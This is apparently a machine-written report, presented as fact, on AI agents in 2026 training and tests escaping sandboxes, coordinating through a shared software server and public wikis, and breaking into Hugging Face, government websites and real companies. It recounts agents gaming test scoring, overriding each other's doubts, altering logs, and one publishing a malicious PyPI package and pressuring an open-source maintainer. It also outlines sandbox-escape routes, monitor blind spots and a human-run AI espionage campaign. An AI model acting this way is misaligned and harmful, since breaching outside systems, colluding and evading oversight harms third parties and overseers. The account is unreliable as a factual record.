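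Passing a faulty programming test is very different from breaking into another company's server, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. But a training platform has the main conditions for cheating to spread, because it accepts or rejects work automatically and runs many copies of the same model. Agents on most training jobs can't see each other's work, which should prevent this kind of spread. That protection disappears when developers train agents in teams or when agents find their own way to communicate. Agents found their own way through a message board before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

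### What coordination costs

Agents that work together use some of their tokens to coordinate. Kim and colleagues found that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Teams that combined a coordinator with direct messages between members needed the most. Since inference is the scarce resource in a large attack, an attacker has to weigh coordination against the simpler option of using the same tokens for more separate attempts.

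Teams also duplicate work. In the teams that Kim and colleagues measured, between 41% and 50% of the subtasks were done by more than one agent. Some repetition catches mistakes, but an attacker gains little from having ten agents scan the same machine, and its owner is more likely to notice.

Mistakes can spread as well. Kim and colleagues estimated that the extra work caused by errors passing through a team was 17.2 times the single-agent level when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, and 4.4 times with a coordinator. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, to about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

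Shared knowledge can make agents perform worse if it is wrong or irrelevant. Peng and colleagues switched off the knowledge bases of six hacking systems, and three then did clearly better, with one improving from 42 points to 57. The stored information often came from a different kind of target and misled the agents.

### Noise and detection

On a defended network, every attempt can also set off an alarm. Suppose that an attempt has a probability p of success and a probability q of raising an alarm, and that the defender shuts the attacker out at the first alarm. If the attempts come one after another, the chance of getting in first is

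p / (p + q)

With p = 0.1% and q = 1%, this is about 9%. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so 100,000 agents would do no better than one agent with plenty of time.

Large numbers help only if the agents act before the defender can respond. If 5,000 independent attempts arrived within a few minutes, there would be a 99.3% chance that at least one would succeed, but they would also set off about 50 alarms. That might suit an attacker who wants to steal a file or cause damage quickly, but it would be useless for spying on a network for months, where a single careful agent would be better.

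Attacks on many networks at once are harder to deal with because each owner sees only a small part of the activity. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that such a campaign could flood the systems that organisations use to share warnings. An attacker could also spread the work across several AI companies' models, so that no company sees enough of it to recognise an attack.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that defenders set up decoy systems to attract AI agents and record how they behave. Decoys could be particularly effective against a swarm, because an agent that shares what it finds on a fake server may lead others to waste time there too.

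## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox and task and no direct internet access, but the agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and worked together for days. This is the best-documented example of agents attacking unprompted. It is directly relevant to training platforms because OpenAI used the same system of isolated containers for training and testing.

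OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published accounts of the attack. OpenAI also gave access to outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' messages and written reasoning to examine how they cooperated and why they joined in.

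### How the messages began

OpenAI's agents installed software from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. Many sandboxes could reach this server, and the server could reach the internet to fetch new software. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent could not get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file if they found it. Other agents found the note the next day and added their own, using the server as a message board.

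The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Training |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the software server | Training |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on the server | Evaluation |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents causes the server to fail | Shared server |
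| 8 July | Agents start a new message board on the rebuilt server and reach the internet again | Evaluation |
| 9 July | Agents take over an outside sandbox and use it as a base | Evaluation |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off | Evaluation |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible | – |
| 19 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation | Evaluation |
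| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | – |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports | – |

The attack on Hugging Face happened during evaluation, but some of the behaviour behind it came from training. OpenAI trained the main model involved, an unreleased research model, while the first message board was active. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, during one of the training runs behind this model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, so training made this behaviour more likely.

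OpenAI believes the messaging came from training in which it let agents work in teams. The agents seem to have applied what they learned to settings where OpenAI wanted them to work alone. During the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI found this afterwards by searching old records for this kind of behaviour, so the trend shows how the habit may have formed but does not prove that the habit caused the attack. Willison (2026), in *My comment on Now we have a timeline*, had already suspected in early August that training was the key to what went wrong.

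On 13 May, two months before the attack, an agent in training was looking for the same missing file in an experiment to which OpenAI had given some web access. It found a stranger's Hugging Face login exposed online and used it to search for the file. This was far less serious than the July attack, but it shows that agents can misuse outside systems during training as well as testing.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier. An internal team saw the message board and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents that were using the server to exchange messages and probe the network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the board. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand what the messages meant, and testing resumed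 on 7 July.

### The attack

OpenAI then started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the test in which agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security work in order to measure what the models could do.

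Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. An agent that could not solve its task but had a large reasoning budget had plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

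Late on 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though news reports sometimes give the number of attackers as 1,200.

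On 9 July, agents broke into a sandbox that someone else had rented from the cloud company Modal, which gave them easier access to the internet. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face logins that users had exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return private files, including credentials for the company's own systems. Another agent repeated the attack and shared its method, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join.

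About 11 hours later, an agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours after that, agents had administrator-level access to parts of several server clusters.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all 11 that the investigators' analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them but could not find out which one. The attack continued without them, and other agents downloaded some of Hugging Face's source code almost a day later. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July.

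*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face as reporting that it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July. Dubach gives the exact sum of the daily totals as 17,613. The count starts with activity on the outside sandbox, two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

### What the agents reached and what harm followed

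The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging system. The private data they copied included a 731 MB file connected with CyberGym, a security test similar to ExploitGym. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but the change never entered the company's software.

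The known harm is small compared with that level of access. Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It also checked the software it supplies to others and found it clean. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer or partner data. Hugging Face had to rebuild the servers and replace the credentials, and reported the attack to law enforcement.

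The harm was limited partly because the agents were looking for information. One agent found a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to do either because of the ethical risks, although it kept using stolen credentials. A human attacker trying to cause damage might have used the same key to shut the servers down.

OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents used four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic, another to store data, and the other two only to read information.

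The attack on OpenAI's own systems may matter more to the argument about platforms. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster that supported OpenAI's sandboxes and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. In a separate test that day, a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights on the software server. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts and six sets of containers that agents had created.

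Agents that control a platform could in principle start more sandboxes for themselves. The published accounts describe only a few cases of this, and the agents would still have needed OpenAI's other machines for inference. But this attack shows that an unprompted attack can use more capacity than the owner originally assigned.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 17 July, after reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which linked the two investigations. The agents had worked largely through outside services, which probably made it harder for Hugging Face to trace the attack to OpenAI.

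### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the main message board opened, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget joined. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. During its active periods, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Many agents split their assignments into parts and passed the parts on. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 agents chosen at random and found that nine had received work that began with this coordinator.

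The agents also developed rules for working together. They set up personal mailboxes, marked some shared resources as belonging to particular agents, and used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop others from interfering. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The agents shared more than 5,000 files, many of them reusable code packages.

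Sharing these files let agents begin where others had finished. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents looked for credentials while others tried to find new flaws, move between servers or coordinate the work. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part before one showed that it could read private files. Participation then rose quickly to more than 90%.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left and asked them to run experiments that might crash their sandboxes. One agent received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Others arranged for information about the scoring software to reach the board after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer use it themselves.

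But coordination often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Others blocked shared channels with too many updates and ignored requests to pause. Wrong theories about why sandboxes were restarting also spread on the board and led agents to prepare for restarts that did not happen.

Agents could also pressure each other to act despite their doubts. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task covered only the test target. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

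### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, was that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. They had inferred that Hugging Face might store solutions to ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution". If that explanation is right, the attack was a fairly simple case of reward hacking.

Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents attacked Hugging Face for a less direct reason. They hoped to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could make a cheat look legitimate. Soon after the board opened, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret text, or flag, that ExploitGym uses to check for success. They did not submit it because they had read the test's published paper and concluded that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flag.

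The investigators had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave for joining, allowing more than one reason each. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scoring software or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scoring for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels in detail. The two motives also overlap, because another agent's record could reveal both a solution and how the software had scored it.

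The agents had misunderstood how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI's version did not check how they obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they already had, and attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

This makes it harder to predict which outside systems agents might attack. A developer could try to find and protect every place that stores a test's answers, but the agents in this case often acted on only a vague possibility that Hugging Face held something useful. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that old records might be worth having even if they contained no solution.

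Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one refused to take part. Another asked the board whether to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none of them did.

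### How reliable the investigation is

The three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, working with about 1,300 agent records and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their report was 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own technical account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free model use that Wijk and colleagues value at roughly $400,000.

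OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the May training runs or the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July. Evidence on those events comes mainly from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cases they describe. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that concern about discouraging future investigations affected some of their decisions about the report.

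The investigation's most unusual weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, did much of the analysis. Many of the records were millions of tokens long, so people could not read them all in the time available. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had written an innocent-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators did not catch the model lying but could not rule out that it had.

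Agents had also altered some of the evidence. About 7% of the records contained false tool output, although the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says such attempts did not affect the logs its scoring software and monitors use. The two accounts appear to conflict unless those logs were separate from the records the investigators received.

The evidence for the break-in is stronger, because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it before learning that OpenAI was responsible. Claims about the agents' motives and the value of their cooperation are less certain, because they rely heavily on an AI model's interpretation of other models' reasoning.

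### The five steps in light of the attack

The case supports step 1, that large agent platforms exist, but adds little evidence about their maximum size. OpenAI could run tens of thousands of agents during one round of testing. About 700 of them took part in the attack, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of sandboxes on the largest platforms.

The attack is strong evidence for step 2, that agents on a platform can reach outside targets. The agents had no direct internet access but reached the internet through a server they needed for ordinary work. OpenAI rebuilt that server and closed some of the routes that agents had used, but agents reached the internet again within two days.

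Step 3 concerns the skill of individual agents. The attack goes beyond most published tests because the target was a real company with people defending it. The agents used logins that other people had left exposed, but they also found previously unknown flaws in both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's defenders stopped the agents after they had been inside for more than two days. This is good evidence that these agents could break into a serious company, but not that they could stay hidden for months.

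The case also gives some support to step 4, the claim that large numbers of agents or coordination between them add harm. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But many of those goals involved cheating on the test, and in the Hugging Face attack one agent found both the logins and the first way to read private files. Nobody has repeated the attack with ten agents, or with 700 that could not communicate.

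The actions that Hugging Face could recover average only about 160 an hour, which a handful of agents could manage, though the real rate was probably higher. The attack also continued after the main coordinators stopped, although the remaining agents could still use credentials and tools that others had shared. Coordination probably made the attack faster and broader, but a much smaller group might have caused a similar breach.

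Having tens of thousands of agents running probably also helped by making it more likely that at least one would discover how to leave a message and that others would find it. Most of the agents did not have to be good at attacking, because one useful discovery could spread to the rest.

On step 5, the case suggests that a human attacker could fairly easily get the same capacity elsewhere. All 700 sandboxes could fit on a single DeepSeek server, even in the better-isolated microVMs. At the rates in the earlier cost example, running 700 agents for two and a half days would cost about $10,000 with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash or $1.1 million with Claude Fable 5.2. The harder part would be getting a model capable enough and willing to carry out the attack.

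The case applies less to ordinary use of OpenAI's models because OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its usual instructions and agent software made the research infrastructure attacks on ExploitGym more than 100 times less likely. This is reassuring about OpenAI's commercial products, but less so about training and testing, where developers often run models without the same protections. A malicious owner can also switch the safeguards off.

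### A warning shot or an accident

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, considers the incident a major warning about losing control of AI systems. She said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Platformer reports that the investigation changed her understanding of the attack by showing that it involved more agents and message boards than previously known, and that some agents had ended their runs early to help the others.

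Cotra's interpretation fits what the agents did after they found each other. Most joined an attack they had reason to think was wrong, and none warned the people running the test. This is a serious failure if a developer expects agents to report each other's misconduct.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in a post quoted in The Peak's *The tech world is getting nervous about AI safety*, arguing that the public evidence does not rule out agents having set up lasting operations inside OpenAI, beyond human control, after 12 July. The outside investigators could not check this because their investigation period ended on 13 July. OpenAI found that agents had left behind keys that another model later used, but it also began a full rebuild of the affected cluster and shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack. The evidence does not show that any agents kept running without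 OpenAI's knowledge.

Sceptics put more weight on human mistakes. In July, *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* pointed out that all the information available at the time came from interested parties, that somebody might have configured the systems badly, and that the story made OpenAI's models look impressive. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* argues that OpenAI should have relied more on other controls after removing the models' behavioural safeguards. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the incident a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that complex, closely connected systems tend to produce. Stratechery's *Hugging Face* considers the lessons more encouraging than many people think.

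The later reports support much of the sceptical case. OpenAI gave many sandboxes access to one shared server, set tasks that may have had no solution and let a test continue after an alert. A better decision at any of these points might have prevented the attack. The objection in July that the sources had a stake in the story is weaker now that outsiders have examined the agents' records, although OpenAI limited the outsiders' work.

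But human mistakes, such as a badly configured server, explain how the agents got the opportunity better than they explain why hundreds of agents used it to break into another company. Under either explanation, training platforms face the same danger, because developers will keep making configuration mistakes and the agents on their platforms may be able to find and exploit them.

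## Other outside attacks by agents under test or in training

In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into outside systems that their developers had not meant them to touch. Several of these break-ins happened before the July attack on Hugging Face, but came to light only when that attack led developers and outside researchers to search old records.

### OpenAI's web research agents

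OpenAI tests some of its agents on obscure questions that they have to answer by searching the web, so it deliberately gives them limited internet access. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes a group of these agents that discovered they could edit public wikis and used them to exchange thousands of messages and work on the test together. SecurityWeek puts the number of edits at 15,000 to 18,000. When a moderator tried to delete the agents' posts, the agents changed the style of their posts.

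The editing began in May and went unnoticed for three months, until outside researchers found it. They published their discovery on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. It replied the next day that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how developers share such incidents.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI safety organisation, found traces of similar agents in the public records of urlquery.net, a service that opens suspicious web pages and reports what is on them (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). An agent that cannot visit a site directly can ask urlquery.net to visit it instead. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them from the site in the normal way. When that failed, it tried a tool that turns web pages into plain text, and then hid a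 small program inside a web address. Thousands of requests from mid-April onwards used the same trick.

Agents also tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25–26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site on 20–21 June. None of the tasks involved hacking, and the agents tried it only after failing to get the data by ordinary means. Cable and colleagues saw only a few attack attempts at each site and no sign that any had worked, but they could not see private scans, which urlquery.net also allows.

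Cable and colleagues linked the Data USA and Australian attempts to OpenAI because their targets, tactics and timing matched those of the wiki messages. The requests with programs hidden in web addresses also dropped off on the same day as the wiki activity. This evidence is circumstantial but hard to explain as coincidence. Cable and colleagues did not link the New Mexico attempt to OpenAI in this way.

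A week later, a second Transluce report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), described a closer match. It found that agents had made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, using a Portuguese web archive to fetch the pages. In one request, an agent entered "1 OR 1=1" as the state number. This is a simple SQL injection, an input that a badly written site passes to its database as part of a command. Because 1 always equals 1, such a site might return every record instead of one state's. The attempt failed, and the department saw no effect on its services.

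More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of these used search settings that fit one DeepSearchQA question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in four states. DeepSearchQA is a public test from Google. Anyone could have typed the tag, so it doesn't prove who sent the requests, but the search settings leave little doubt about what the agents were looking for. Cable and colleagues were less sure who was behind 13 attack attempts on Canada's national archive by agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911.

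The list of affected sites grew as more people looked. Nolan (2026) reported the first additions on 9 September in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reported that by 1 October the security company Asymmetric Security had counted 55 sites from which agents had taken data, including the FBI's crime statistics site and the Mayo Clinic's site. Most of the data was public, so much of this activity was closer to aggressive scraping than to hacking. OpenAI says it has contacted dozens of affected organisations.

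### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

At least one of OpenAI's attempts on a government site succeeded. On 18 June, an agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (the government's account is in Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). It made the server run its instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. Deutscher (2026), in *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, reports that OpenAI's evaluation asked questions about Australia and agents began looking for private datasets when public sources did not answer them. The agents did not get any patient data.

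The Medicare portal and the Institute of Health and Welfare are separate sites, though Deutscher treats them as one target. Transluce's evidence concerns the institute. OpenAI itself is the source for its link to the portal breach, which makes that link firmer than one based on matching tactics.

OpenAI found the breach in mid-August while reviewing old training and evaluation records. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Staff read it the next day but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September.

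OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised again at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). By then, OpenAI had notified Australia about a sixth government site.

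OpenAI says the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". Access during training is more worrying, because the training may have rewarded the break-in.

### Claude's attacks during security exercises

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises that the security company Irregular had built. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

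In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It stole credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records. In another exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realized that the company was real.

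Claude Mythos 5 carried out the most elaborate attack. A document in its exercise contained instructions for a made-up company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 therefore published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and first tried to find money for a phone number so that it could get one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

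Fifteen real systems installed the package in about an hour, before PyPI's security software removed it. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. When Anthropic published its report on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

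In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that the real companies were part of the exercise. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

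In these experiments, by contrast, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented its four break-ins. Such instructions would probably have done less to restrain Mythos 5.

Anthropic tested whether newer models behave better by simulating parts of the incidents. In one simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. The statement was correct, so the results may not carry over to real targets.

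Cimpanu (2026) reports a similar incident at Meta in *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into an unnamed company during a test at Irregular, and Meta also blamed a configuration mistake. Because Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's one involve the same supplier, they are weaker evidence of a general pattern than five unrelated failures would be.

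### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

Unlike Anthropic, AISI knew that its agents were online. In July 2026, it ran a cyber-range challenge 122 times with seven models and gave them internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

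In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. The agent also sent malicious files to individuals and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

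AISI ran the agents separately, but one left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and followed. According to Cimpanu, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another agent had left, which was one of its two actions. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, and 9 in 43 may overstate how often Mythos 5 would start such an attack without help from earlier runs.

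AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security software flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the agents within about an hour and later found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had made the challenge look impossible to solve without going beyond its limits. The mistake can only be part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

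AISI could not be certain when the agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, or how far they believed they were in a fictional test, and its early analysis had mixed results. It had seen only a small number of events under very specific conditions, so it could not estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Task | Agents | Internet access | Who noticed, and when | Known harm |
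|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, wikis and data sites | Web research | Many, some sharing messages | On purpose, with limits | Outside researchers, after about three months | Unwanted wiki edits; mostly public data taken |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Web research | – | On purpose, with limits | OpenAI, after about two months | Non-public statistics taken |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Hacking exercises | One in each of seven runs | By mistake | Anthropic, after up to seven months | Credentials and data taken, records deleted |
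| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | Hacking exercise | – | By mistake | – | One company breached |
| AISI | Hacking exercise | 10 separate runs, some reusing others' accounts | On purpose | AISI, after three days | None found |

Each agent in the Claude incidents worked alone, which shows that agents can break into a real company without coordinating. In total, these agents did more known damage than the much larger number of agents doing web research for OpenAI. Large numbers mainly helped OpenAI's agents make more requests and reach more sites. Sharing also let useful discoveries outlast the agent that made them, and AISI's test shows this can happen even when the tester runs each agent separately.

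Accidental internet access is the easier kind to fix, because a developer can check that a sandbox is offline before starting a test. Agents that do web research need some access, and limiting them to a list of permitted sites may fail if one of those sites will fetch pages from any other site, as urlquery.net and the Portuguese archive did. DeepSeek's agents exploited a similar weakness when they used permitted download services to find solutions.

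It is hard to say how often agents attack. Anthropic's first review found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500, while AISI found them in 10 of 122. However, Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whereas all of AISI's agents had it. An agent with an open connection and a very hard task is probably much more likely to attack than Anthropic's overall rate.

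The evidence about training is mixed. Cable and colleagues found that agents' methods became more aggressive between November 2025 and June 2026, which is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over several training runs but does not prove it. Anthropic's larger search covered reinforcement learning and found no further serious incidents. Anthropic's four known cases all came from hacking exercises, in which Claude had instructions to attack something. OpenAI's web research agents had no such instructions, so their behaviour is better evidence that an agent with a peaceful task may start hacking.

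Models from other developers have also shown milder signs of this behaviour. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's finding that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get around registration and bot checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency site while answering public test questions. The investigation did not establish that any of them succeeded.

For the unprompted route, evidence from several developers and more than one kind of task now supports the premise that agents will sometimes attack outside systems. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned tasks. This apparent lack of other goals probably limited the damage, but it did not make the victims easier to predict. One company merely shared its name with a fictional target, and another was scanning new software for malware.

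## How human attackers use groups of agents today

Hackers already use groups of AI agents to attack networks. In the campaigns investigators have described, a single operator usually runs one to a few dozen agents on ordinary servers. No published case involves a training platform.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the earliest well-known case. According to Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, Anthropic had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It broke into "a handful" of them.

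The hackers built software that let Claude run freely available hacking tools, and they divided the work among subagents. The subagents' tasks included scanning for weaknesses, checking stolen logins and extracting data, according to PwC's *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* (2025). Each task looked legitimate on its own. The hackers also told Claude that it was helping to fix weaknesses in the targets' systems.

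Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, from reconnaissance to judging the value of the stolen data. People supervised the operation and, according to BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, chose the targets. The percentage is a poor guide to how much the campaign depended on people, because choosing a target may take a few minutes but determines the work that follows.

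The number of agents is unclear, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second. In the earlier cost example, an agent wrote 20 tokens a second and a typical step took 214 tokens, so each agent would make a request about every 11 seconds. Three requests a second would need about 30 agents. The hackers' software may have worked quite differently, but the rate suggests dozens of agents, not thousands.

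Outside researchers questioned how well the campaign had worked. Claude sometimes reported stealing data and credentials that it had made up, and some researchers noted that malware written by AI is often poor. Others wanted Anthropic to publish more that defenders could use, such as sample prompts. The doubts about effectiveness fit Anthropic's own account, which described only a handful of break-ins. The lack of detail matters more for the 80% to 90% figure, because outsiders cannot check it.

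Anthropic spent ten days investigating the campaign's extent and banned accounts as it found them, according to its announcement, carried in Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). It could do this because the hackers used a closed model on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

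### A DeepSeek agent and more than 460 targets

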